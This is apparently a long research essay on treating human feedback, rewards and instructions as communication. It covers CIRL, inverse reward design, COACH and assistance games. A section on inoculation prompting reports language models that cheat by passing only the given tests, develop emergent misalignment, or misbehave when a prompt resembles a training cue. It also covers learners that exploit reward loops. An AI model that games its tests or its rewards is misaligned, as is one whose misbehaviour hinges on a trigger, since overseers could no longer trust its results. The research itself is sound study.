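Steiner raised a similar doubt when he discussed fixed points with Demski. He was not sure that finding one would achieve much unless the starting point was already benign in a strong sense. The pinch and dash example supports his doubt, since a learner who starts at 40% also reaches a fixed point, but the wrong one. Demski agreed that consistency alone was not enough, and wanted the system to reach it through a sufficiently humanlike process of deliberation.

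Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had earlier proposed that corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, has a basin of attraction. He argued that a system that is corrigible enough helps people find and fix its remaining faults, whereas Wentworth's learner has to remove its errors by interpreting messages correctly.

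## Reading rewards and punishments as messages

A learner can use a teacher's praise and blame in two different ways. It can choose whatever actions bring the most praise, as most programs that learn from rewards do. Or it can treat praise as evidence about which actions the teacher thinks are good.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that the second way suits rewards that come from people. They describe a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and scolds her for keeping them to herself. If she shares only to earn his praise, she has no reason to share when he is out of the room. But if she takes his praise as a sign that sharing is worthwhile, she will keep sharing when he is away, and may discover that it wins her friends.

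The two kinds of learner differ most in how they respond to silence. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of being right, and a teacher praises right actions 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. For a learner that treats praise as evidence, one round of praise raises the probability that the action is right to 82%, and a second raises it to 95%. If the teacher then leaves, the learner gets no new evidence, so the probability stays at 95%. A learner that values the action by its average reward, with 1 point for praise, gives it a value of 1 after two rounds of praise. After eight more rounds without praise, that value has fallen to 0.2.

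Silence can be informative if the teacher is still watching. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two programs that interpret feedback in light of the trainer's strategy, because some trainers use silence as a signal. If a trainer stays silent after 60% of right actions but only 20% of wrong ones, silence should raise the learner's confidence that an action was right from 50% to 75%.

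Treating feedback as evidence also lets a learner draw conclusions about actions it has not tried. In another example from Ho and colleagues, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could get onto the counter and play with a shiny knife. If he works out what she has in mind, he can infer that she objects to the whole plan and leave the knife alone too. Ho and colleagues say the evidence that people have the necessary abilities is circumstantial, since much of it comes from studies of how children imitate.

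### Earning praise by undoing progress

A learner that collects praise can go wrong even while the teacher is present. Suppose a dog has to walk four steps along a path to a house. Its owner gives it 1 point of praise for each step forward and a scolding worth minus 0.5 points for each step back. The lesson ends when the dog enters the house or after ten steps.

| What the dog does | Steps forward | Steps back | Total |
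|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the house | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Steps back once on the way | 5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Steps back three times on the way | 7 | 3 | 5.5 |

Each time the dog steps back and then forward again, it loses half a point and gains a whole one. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle, a loop that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward.

Without a time limit, the dog may never go in. Suppose it stands at the door and has a discount factor of 0.9. Entering the house is worth 1 point. Stepping back and then forward is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, and the dog can repeat this forever, with each loop counting 0.81 times as much as the one before. The loops add up to about 2.1 points, so staying outside is worth about twice as much as finishing the task.

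The owner could break the cycle by scolding each step back as strongly as she praises each step forward. But in a larger garden she would have to anticipate every possible loop. She could also save her praise until the dog enters the house, but then the dog would get little guidance on the way. If the learner instead treats feedback as evidence, praise for a forward step makes it more confident that forward is right, and it gains nothing by going back to hear the praise again.

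### How people train virtual dogs

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used positive reward cycles to find out which kind of learner people have in mind. Participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles, where a path led around a garden to a house. After each step the dog took, they chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats.

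In the first experiment, people responded to 24 separate dogs that each took a single step. Of 39 people, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop. This count relied partly on people's own judgments of which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would like, so most of them were offering a loop they thought a dog would enjoy. The result was similar whether the options were all physical, such as shocks and biscuits, or all verbal.

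In the next two experiments, people trained a single dog that improved over several days whatever they did. On a later day, the dog walked up the path, cut through the garden and returned to its starting point. The table shows the total feedback for this six-step loop, counting praise as 0.5 and treats as 1.

| Situation | Average total for the loop |
|---|---|
| Separate dogs, one step each | 1.20 |
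| One dog, after two perfect days | 0.67 |
| One dog, after seven perfect days | 0.19 |

The last figure is not clearly different from zero. By then people were praising correct steps less, though they had not stopped.

Three larger experiments, with 180 people each, used programs that actually learned from the feedback. Two programs treated it as evidence about the right route, and four tried to maximise it. All six could learn the task from a simulated teacher that punished wrong turns and rewarded only the dog's arrival. With human teachers, the programs that treated feedback as evidence learned to go to the house. The others learned to stay on the path, but many walked back and forth on it to collect praise. People did not praise these learners any less. In one experiment, they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at collecting it. The results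 were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old.

These experiments are good evidence that people do not design their feedback for a learner that maximises it, but weaker evidence about what people do expect. In the first experiment, only 15 people clearly praised right steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which Ho and colleagues had not predicted from either theory. People may also fail to notice the loops, since Ho and colleagues say that even those who understand reinforcement learning often create them by mistake.

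*Punishment*, a study of whether people see punishment as an incentive or as communication, tests their expectations more directly. Its participants expected a punishment that conveyed a message but left the offender no worse off to work as well as one that left the offender worse off. They would not expect this if they thought punishment worked only by being unpleasant.

### Feedback on what the learner does now

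When people train a dog, their response to a step also depends on how the dog behaved before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, "bad" dogs walked straight across the green, "alright" dogs took a long detour and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour. People rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

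| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

No fixed reward for that step could be positive for one dog and negative for another. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's feedback follows what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from s onward. Suppose the shortest route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk across the green 0. The advantage of the detour, Q(s, a) − V(s), is then 6 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −4 for the good dog. The formula explains why people praised the bad dog, but not why they punished the alright dog for doing no worse than before. They may have expected it to improve after two rounds of training.

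Feedback of this kind is more like a message than a payment. In the game where children call out "warmer" and "colder", "warmer" means closer than before, so a player has to know their previous position to interpret it. Similarly, "good dog" means different things to dogs with different habits.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this into a learning program called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Its basic rule for adjusting the learner's settings θ is

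change in θ = η × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of the action the learner has just taken, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the settings to make it more likely, f is the feedback and η controls the size of the adjustment. Praise therefore makes the last action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. Silence changes nothing, so a teacher can stop praising a habit once the learner has acquired it.

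An earlier program, TAMER, learns to predict the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two programs on a small wheeled robot. They taught TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward because the small reward had lowered its prediction for staying still below its prediction for driving. With COACH, any reward for staying still would have made it more likely to do so again. COACH learned all five behaviours in the study in less than two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the program worked.

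COACH's designers decided in advance that feedback measures improvement. This assumption is the program's human model, so COACH does not infer what its teacher means. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, also considered teachers who reward each step by its immediate benefit and teachers who give 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one. They found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour because it ignores the discount factor, and they proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with all three kinds of feedback.

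The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that the lesson never ends, so a learner that always acts correctly earns 1 at every step forever. E-COACH also credits each piece of feedback to the steps before it, so in effect it maximises the discounted total. If the lesson ended at the door of the house, the positive reward cycle would return. With a discount factor of 0.9, going in would be worth 1 point and stepping back and forth would be worth 4.7.

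### What preference training leaves out

When developers train a language model on people's comparisons of answers, they usually turn the comparisons into scores with the noisy-choice rule that Jeon and colleagues applied to many kinds of feedback. This rule is also called the Boltzmann rule or, for comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. The training program searches for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most likely. It normally uses one fixed value of β, which measures how reliably people pick the option they value more, so it treats every rater as equally reliable on every question.

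Comparisons avoid one of the problems with praise, because the baseline cancels out if raters judge both answers against the same one. In the dog example, the shortest route beats the detour by 4 points whatever the dog did before. The baseline doesn't cancel out in ratings of single answers. Metz and colleagues fit their model to ratings by minimising the squared error, which pulls its prediction towards the average rating. If half the teachers gave the detour 9.8 and half gave it −10.8, the model would predict about −0.5. That would be a sensible prediction if people hardly cared about the detour, but the teachers were telling one dog that it had improved and another that it had got worse.

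But the noisy-choice rule doesn't account for the reason behind a choice. If 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A gets the same lead in score whether it was more accurate, it only looked more thorough, or raters wanted to discourage something in B. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers, so the raters' judgments become a quantity to maximise.

### Changing the apparent reason for an answer

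Developers can also supply a reason themselves by changing the instruction that accompanies a training example, a technique called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained the language model GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits. They then added "You always speak in Spanish" to the same examples and trained the model again. When prompted without that instruction, the new model answered in English but still often used capitals.

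We would expect this from a learner that infers why the trainer chose each answer. Suppose two explanations are equally likely: the trainer always wants Spanish, or the trainer wants English unless an instruction specifies something else. If nobody has asked for Spanish, a trainer who wants English might still show a Spanish answer 5% of the time by mistake. A single Spanish answer then raises the probability that the trainer always wants Spanish from 50% to about 95%. If the instruction does specify Spanish, both kinds of trainer would show a Spanish answer, so the probability stays at 50%.

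The technique also works on more serious problems. A model that learns to write insecure code may also misbehave in unrelated conversations, for instance by praising Nazis. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced it by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. Examples that express odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment, and the same sentence helped with those. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malicious intent in the examples, and that the instruction explains it away.

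In a separate paper, also with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that cheated by passing only the test provided. When the training instructions asked for such programs, the model cheated less afterwards. With two of the four instructions, it also solved more problems than before training, although every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt.

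### Other explanations for inoculation

A model does not need to think about its trainer for any of this to happen. Training changes a model most when the model gives the right answer a low probability. In the simplest case, if the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the push towards Spanish is proportional to 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 99%, the push is proportional to 0.01. Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They found that instructions relying on the names "Alice" and "Bob" worked as inoculations only after they had taught the model that Alice answers in capitals and Bob answers in Spanish. "You are Alice" then makes capitals more likely without mentioning what the trainer wants.

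Wichers and colleagues found that instructions usually worked better if they had made the original model misbehave more. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. Both explanations predict this, because an instruction that clearly requests a behaviour also makes it less surprising. The fifth case fits less well, because the instructions to cheat had no visible effect on one model before training but still reduced its cheating afterwards. However, that model had not yet learned to follow instructions and may have learned to do so from the same examples.

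Small changes in wording can have large effects, which is a problem for the idea that models infer the trainer's wishes. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model less likely to agree with users' mistakes, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked far less well, even though a person would see little difference between the two requests.

A third possibility is that the model learns to misbehave whenever a prompt resembles the one from training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence for this in *Conditional misalignment*. Their inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction in form, even if it meant the opposite. A learner that had understood the instruction as the reason for the bad answers would not take its opposite as permission to misbehave. The effect weakened but did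 not disappear when the models trained on answers they had written themselves or on examples that included reasoning. This matters in practice because, as Dubiński and colleagues note, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

Later work supports this explanation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker for quarantined examples. On questions similar to the training data, a prompt with a quarantine cue raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. Models often still misbehaved when the prompt denied that the quarantine applied or replaced the marker with English synonyms, although the effect varied widely between training runs.

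*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a more selective version of the technique. In all 36 comparisons, this version reduced the unwanted behaviour when models were not asked for it. In one test, a model scored 90.6 out of 100 for writing in capitals when given the exact training instruction, but only 14.0 when asked directly for capitals in other prompts. So this model had tied the behaviour more to the wording of the training instruction than to the request it expressed.

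*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the sentence with a learned label that no typed text can reproduce. On a programming task, two of three models cheated far less often than after the selective method, but typed descriptions of the cheating still brought it back in one of those two. The new method failed on two other tasks. In one, the label itself worked as an instruction to be mean, and in the other, models agreed with wrong answers more often than after the selective method.

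## Learners that assume the human is trying to inform them

The programs that learned from praise in the dog experiments treated it as evidence, but their designers had decided in advance what praise meant. Robotics researchers have tried to derive that meaning instead. They start with a person and a robot who share a goal that only the person knows. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to treat the person's actions as lessons.

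### A game with one shared payoff

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game. The paper describes two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopted a person's rewards as its own would want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, a robot learns too little from watching someone make coffee efficiently. A good teacher would also show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate.

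Formally, the game consists of:

- the possible states of the world
- the actions available to the person and to the robot
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a parameter θ that describes what the person wants, and a reward function that depends on θ
- the probabilities of the starting state and of each value of θ
- a discount factor

The starting state and θ are chosen at random, and only the person sees θ. The person and the robot then act step by step, watch each other and receive the same reward. The game has no rules about teaching, so the person will teach only if a better-informed robot would increase their shared reward.

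In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Someone just doing the task would make two staples. A robot that expects this will conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5 and make 50 of each.

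| The person makes | Points | The robot makes | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The best demonstration therefore differs from the best performance. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 points and the robot earns 4.1 more. Making one of each is still the better demonstration whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If the robot learns that the person teaches this way, it will take "one of each" to mean that θ is in that range, but it will still make 50 of each. Neither player has a reason to change, so they have reached a fixed point.

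A robot that assumes its demonstrators are experts simply doing the task can be wrong, because people who understand the robot have a reason to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think designers should expect this from experienced users.

They also simulated a robot that learned from routes across a grid with several rewarding areas. An expert's route went straight to the best area and stayed there, while an instructive route could also visit the second-best one. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot learned more from instructive routes, even though it interpreted them as ordinary expert behaviour. Milli and Dragan later proved that, in any game with a shared payoff, a pedagogic teacher with a literal learner does better than a literal teacher with a pedagogic learner.

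The robot did best when it expected the person to be only moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and it couldn't distinguish between rewards with the same best route if it expected perfection.

Finding the best pair of strategies is harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that it can be treated as a problem for a single imaginary coordinator who gives both players their instructions before the person learns θ. They concede that nobody can program a real person this way.

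### Cooking with an unreliable partner

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational person with one who makes mistakes. If b is the robot's current belief about θ, the person chooses action a with a probability that depends on Q, the total reward the team can then expect:

P(a | θ, b) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, b; θ))

new b(θ) ∝ P(a | θ, b) × b(θ)

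A higher β means a more reliable person. The two lines depend on each other, because Q depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on how it interprets a. Fisac and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the end of the task and finding a fixed point at each step. The method comes from Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching, but here the person wants to get dinner made and informs the robot only as far as that helps.

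In the kitchen task, a person and a robot make either a soup of puréed tomatoes with toast or a salad of spinach and tomatoes with toast. The person can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. In one case, the person wants soup, the robot wrongly expects salad, and the person does nothing on the second turn. A robot that assumes the person is just doing the task doesn't realise its mistake. A robot that expects the person to teach it infers that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have chopped the spinach. The person acts the same way with both robots, but only the second finishes the right meal.

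With four possible recipes, the team succeeded this often:

| How reliably the person chooses | Person ignores the robot's beliefs, robot assumes this | Person teaches, robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

Mutual reasoning helps a great deal when the person is fairly reliable, but hardly at all when they are very erratic. These people were simulated and behaved exactly as the robot assumed, so real cooks would probably benefit less.

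As with Paul Revere's lanterns, there can be more than one fixed point. If the person presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, the blue button could just as well mean the red object, as long as both players expect it. Fisac and colleagues note that people usually settle on whichever option stands out, and they think robots will have to learn to do the same.

### A faster way to solve the game

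The imaginary coordinator has too many options to consider. At each step it must choose a complete rule for the person, with an action for every recipe the person might want. With three actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules. The coordinator also chooses one of three actions for the robot, which makes 2,187 options per step.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduces a shortcut that relies on the person already knowing everything relevant. Once we know how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions, we can directly calculate which action is best for a person who wants a given recipe. That leaves only the robot's three actions to choose from. The shortcut doesn't change the solution, and it also works for people who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend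 on how valuable each action is to them.

The table shows how long each method took with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Earlier method | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three ingredients, the earlier method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

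In the solutions, the person again signals by waiting. Suppose a sandwich needs meat and two portions of bread, and soup needs meat, one portion of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat, which both recipes need. A person who wants soup adds tomatoes. Adding bread would leave the robot unsure which recipe the person wants, so a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, which someone cooking alone would never do.

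Malik and colleagues also simulated teams with four possible recipes. When the person taught, the team made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if the person made mistakes. When the person ignored what the robot might learn, this fell to about 70%, or about 40% if the person also made mistakes. They described their pilot study with real people as encouraging but very preliminary.

### A written reward as evidence

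A designer who writes a reward function for a robot is also sending it a message. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that the robot should treat the function as evidence of what the designer wants, taking into account the environments the designer had in mind. Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in those environments:

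P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the designer's environment)

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a target and loses 1 for each step. On the designer's test map, the direct route takes four steps and crosses two tiles of grass, while a dirt path takes six steps. The dirt path earns 4 points. The direct route earns 6 if the designer doesn't mind the robot walking on grass, but 0 if each grass tile should take away another 3 points. The designer writes a reward that sends the robot along the dirt path.

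If β is 1 and the choice is between a reward that leads to the path and one that leads across the grass, a designer who wants to protect the grass will choose the first with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁰), or 98%. A designer who doesn't mind will choose it with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁶), or 12%. A robot that considered both kinds of designer equally likely will now be 89% sure that the designer wants to protect the grass.

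Now suppose the robot comes across lava, which the designer never considered. The test map had no lava, so the robot would have taken the same route there whatever value the written reward gave lava. The written reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot should be as unsure about lava as it was before reading the reward. A literal learner would instead treat lava like dirt, because the written reward happens to do so.

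This information isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a lava tile being worth 20 points less than dirt, the same, or 20 points more. It can take a four-step route across one lava tile or an eight-step detour.

| Route | Lava is bad | Lava is like dirt | Lava is good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

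A robot that maximises its average reward will walk across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. This separate rule makes the robot cautious, since reading the message only makes it uncertain. The same rule would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so they expect that asking the designer will be better.

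In the simulations, 5% of the tiles on the new maps were lava. The robot entered lava less often than a literal learner did, even when it had no lava sensor and had to rely on 50 raw measurements of each tile. The task was much harder when the designer wrote the reward in terms of a classifier's labels, because the classifier sometimes mislabeled lava as the target.

The method also helped when two sensors always gave the same readings on the designer's map but gave different readings for lava. The written reward used one sensor, but a reward using the other would have led to the same behaviour on that map, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

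This method models why the teacher chose the message, but it stops after one round of this reasoning because it assumes the designer expected the robot to take the reward literally. It also requires knowing which environments the designer had in mind, and the true reward has to be close to one the robot can represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that their model of designers' errors is simple and doesn't cover systematic biases.

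### Instructions and descriptions

It can also be unclear how widely a spoken message is supposed to apply. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) give the example of a guide advising mushroom pickers. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", which names one of nine kinds of mushroom, or a description, such as "blue is worth −2", which gives the value of a feature. Instructions are better for a patch the guide can see, but an instruction is little use in a patch without the mushroom it names.

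If the learner will visit H patches, the value of a message to the guide is

(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in other patches

With one patch, only the current patch counts toward the value of what the guide says. With four, the other three make up 75% of the value. In one simulation, the guide points out the spotted red mushroom at short horizons, warns about blue mushrooms at longer ones, and says that green mushrooms are good at the longest. Green is irrelevant to the current patch but is the most useful feature to know about on other patches.

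Ninety-nine people played the guide and sent 2,772 messages to tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. They preferred instructions for tourists with one patch and descriptions for the others, and 96 of them used both. Sumers and colleagues then gave the messages to several programs and measured how well each would do in other patches:

| What the program assumes | Average reward in other patches |
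|---|---|
| Messages are literal | 0.79 |
| The guide has the tourist's true number of patches in mind | 0.93 |
| The guide has some number of patches in mind, which the program infers | 0.94 |

The program that inferred the number of patches for each tourist did better than programs that assumed the same number for every tourist. It generalises more cautiously from an instruction, because an instruction suggests that the guide is thinking mainly of the current patch. It also did slightly better than the program that was given the true number, apparently because people didn't follow the formula exactly. But when the programs could go on to learn from their own mushroom picking, the one given the true number did slightly better.

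Sumers and colleagues model why the guide chose one message over the others, so their learner has a communication prior. However, their model predicted more exaggeration than they found. Saying that spots are worth 2 points when they are worth 1 can lead tourists to better mushrooms, yet people regularly chose the true statement, as Grice would have expected. Descriptions contributed little to the improvement here, but a learner that assumed honesty could infer more from them.

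### An instruction as part of a plan

A request often makes sense only if the listener knows what the speaker is doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player asks a robot for "the red key" when there are three red keys. The robot can tell which one the player needs from the gem they are walking towards. In a household task, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the robot should bring three of each.

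The program CLIPS assumes that the person has made a plan for both of them and mentions a few of its steps. For each possible goal, it calculates how well a plan for that goal would explain the person's movements and words. A language model estimates how likely someone is to use those words when mentioning particular steps.

CLIPS must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person's plan. Otherwise, it might infer from its own inaction so far that the person didn't need help.

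Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems with keys and gems, and showed the same problems to 100 people:

| Who interprets the request | Probability given to the true goal | Precision in choosing how to help |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% |
| People | 67% | 83% |
| CLIPS, using words only | 55% | 90% |
| CLIPS, using movements only | 31% | 43% |
| Better of two literal programs | – | 65% |
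| GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images | 29% | 39% |

No one could have reached 100% in the first column, because some problems had several goals that fitted equally well. GPT-4V is also an old model, so its result is only weak evidence about current ones.

CLIPS only partly models why the person chose the message. It assumes that people mention important steps of their plan but choose among those steps at random, so it draws few conclusions from what they leave out. This can be an advantage. In one problem, the player asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS brings both. A learner that read more into the singular might have brought only one.

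### Assistance on a larger scale

Early cooperative games had at most about twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without having seen the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

A standard reinforcement learning program learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on it. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the program uses these predictions to search through possible moves.

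The assistant practised with a simulated person, which Laidlaw and colleagues built by combining planning towards the goal with data from 18 recorded sessions with five people. In tests with the simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's block changes from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert.

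Players liked how the AssistanceZero assistant responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player removed one block from the top row, it removed the rest of the row. Laidlaw and colleagues list this among the behaviours that emerged from training, along with an understanding of pragmatic communication. But the human model was fixed before the assistant's training began, and it does not explicitly reason about what the assistant will conclude from a move. The assistant treats a removed block as evidence about the player's plan rather than as a deliberate message. AssistanceZero therefore shows that assistance games can work on a large scale, but it doesn't show that a communication prior can.

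They suggest applying the method to language models, with chat messages as the moves. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when it was unsure what the user wanted.

### Corrections with words

A person can also correct a robot by hand while explaining the correction. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from traffic cones and says "Stay away from the cones!" The steering alone is ambiguous, because it also changes the car's lane and its distance from a puddle.

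QuickLAP uses a language model to estimate which features the driver is talking about, how much their weights should change and how clear the words are. It then adjusts each weight by

(v × c + m) / (p × v + 1)

where c is the change suggested by the steering, m is the change suggested by the words, v is the uncertainty about the words and p is the robot's confidence in its current weight. If p is 1 and the words are clear, with v at 0.1, the result is about 9% of c plus 91% of m. If the words are vague and v is 9, it is 90% of c plus 10% of m.

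In a simulation with a cone and a puddle, combining steering with interpreted words reduced QuickLAP's average error in the learned weights to 0.08, from 0.59 with steering alone. Nearly all of the improvement in the simulations came from the words. When fifteen non-expert users taught a simulated car, QuickLAP learned more accurately than programs that used only the steering or only the interpreted words, and the users preferred it to both.

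In QuickLAP, Abi Nader and colleagues assume that people choose words that would move the robot's weights towards the right ones, which gives the driver a communicative aim. They also assume that the driver is content with whatever he or she doesn't mention. But QuickLAP mostly uses the driver's words as a second source of information, and doesn't compare them with other words the driver could have used.

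### Preferences with reasons

Comparisons don't show the reason behind a choice. Suppose a robot always has to choose between a large red box and a small blue one, and people always prefer the large red one. The robot may learn to pick red boxes even though people wanted large ones. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) let people add a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box".

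Their program, ReCouPLe, divides its representation of the behaviour into a part that matches the reason and a part that doesn't, and learns to explain the preference mainly through the first part. When the colours changed, its judgments were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods. It also carried reasons over to new tasks, where robots trained with it did up to twice as well.

ReCouPLe uses the reason as extra information but doesn't model why the person gave that reason rather than another. One version requires the two options to score equally on everything the person didn't mention. That works if the person has given the whole reason, but not if they liked the box for its size and colour and mentioned only the size. Hwang and colleagues have a looser version for such cases, in which other features can matter as long as the stated reason matters most. A learner with a communication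 prior would have to infer whether the person had left something out.

AI companies also give their models reasons in writing. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, the company replaced a list of principles for its Claude models with explanations of why they should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The explanations give a model more information about what the authors want, but the model has a communication prior only if it also considers why they chose to write what they did.

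### What Wentworth leaves open

In the comments on *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, one reader said the proposal was basically cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with a human model smart enough for Gricean communication. Wentworth roughly agreed, but pointed out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning relies on the assumption that what people want takes the form of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The robot in the cooperative game starts with probabilities for θ, and each value of θ stands for a reward function.

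Representing an instruction as a loss can distort what the person meant. Suppose someone tells a robot never to read their diary. If the robot represents this as a large loss each time anyone reads the diary, it will read the diary once to stop someone else from reading it twice. The person may have meant that the robot should never read the diary, even to stop someone else from reading it.

Wentworth's learner starts with beliefs about what messages imply for its own behaviour, not with beliefs directly about values. It therefore doesn't have to assume that people have utility functions or that it should maximise anything itself. It may begin by modelling the person as pursuing a goal, but only as an approximation to get communication started, and it can drop this model later.

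One commenter objected that there are far more possible behaviours than rewards, so the learner would need much more data. Wentworth replied that one of the first messages could be that the desired behaviour roughly maximises some reward. He didn't think this was the right approach, but it shows that his problem need not be much harder than the usual one. The commenter accepted this, provided the learner can understand such a message.

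The extra freedom makes the problem harder to solve in practice. Malik and colleagues could solve their kitchen game quickly because they had a list of recipes and a reward for each. Wentworth offers no comparable method for a learner without such a list, and he acknowledges that most of the cooperative game's difficulties remain in his version.

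## When the person is not the teacher the learner assumes

Most of the people in the cooperative games were simulations that taught exactly as the robot expected. A real person may act literally, without thinking about the robot at all. A designer who can't tell whether a person is teaching has to decide whether it is safer to treat a literal person as a teacher or to read a teacher literally. The theorem that Milli and Dragan proved about games with a shared payoff suggests that reading a teacher literally is safer.

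### Four pairings of teacher and learner

Call the literal teacher H0 and the pedagogic teacher H1, and the literal and pedagogic learners R0 and R1. U(H, R) is the payoff that a pair shares, such as the points they win or the accuracy of the learner's conclusions. The ranking is

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof needs one line for each inequality:

1. R1 is the best possible response to H1, so R0 can't do better with that teacher.
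2. H1 does at least as well as H0 when the learner is R0, because that is what teaching a literal learner means.
3. R0 is the best possible response to H0, so R1 can't do better with that teacher.

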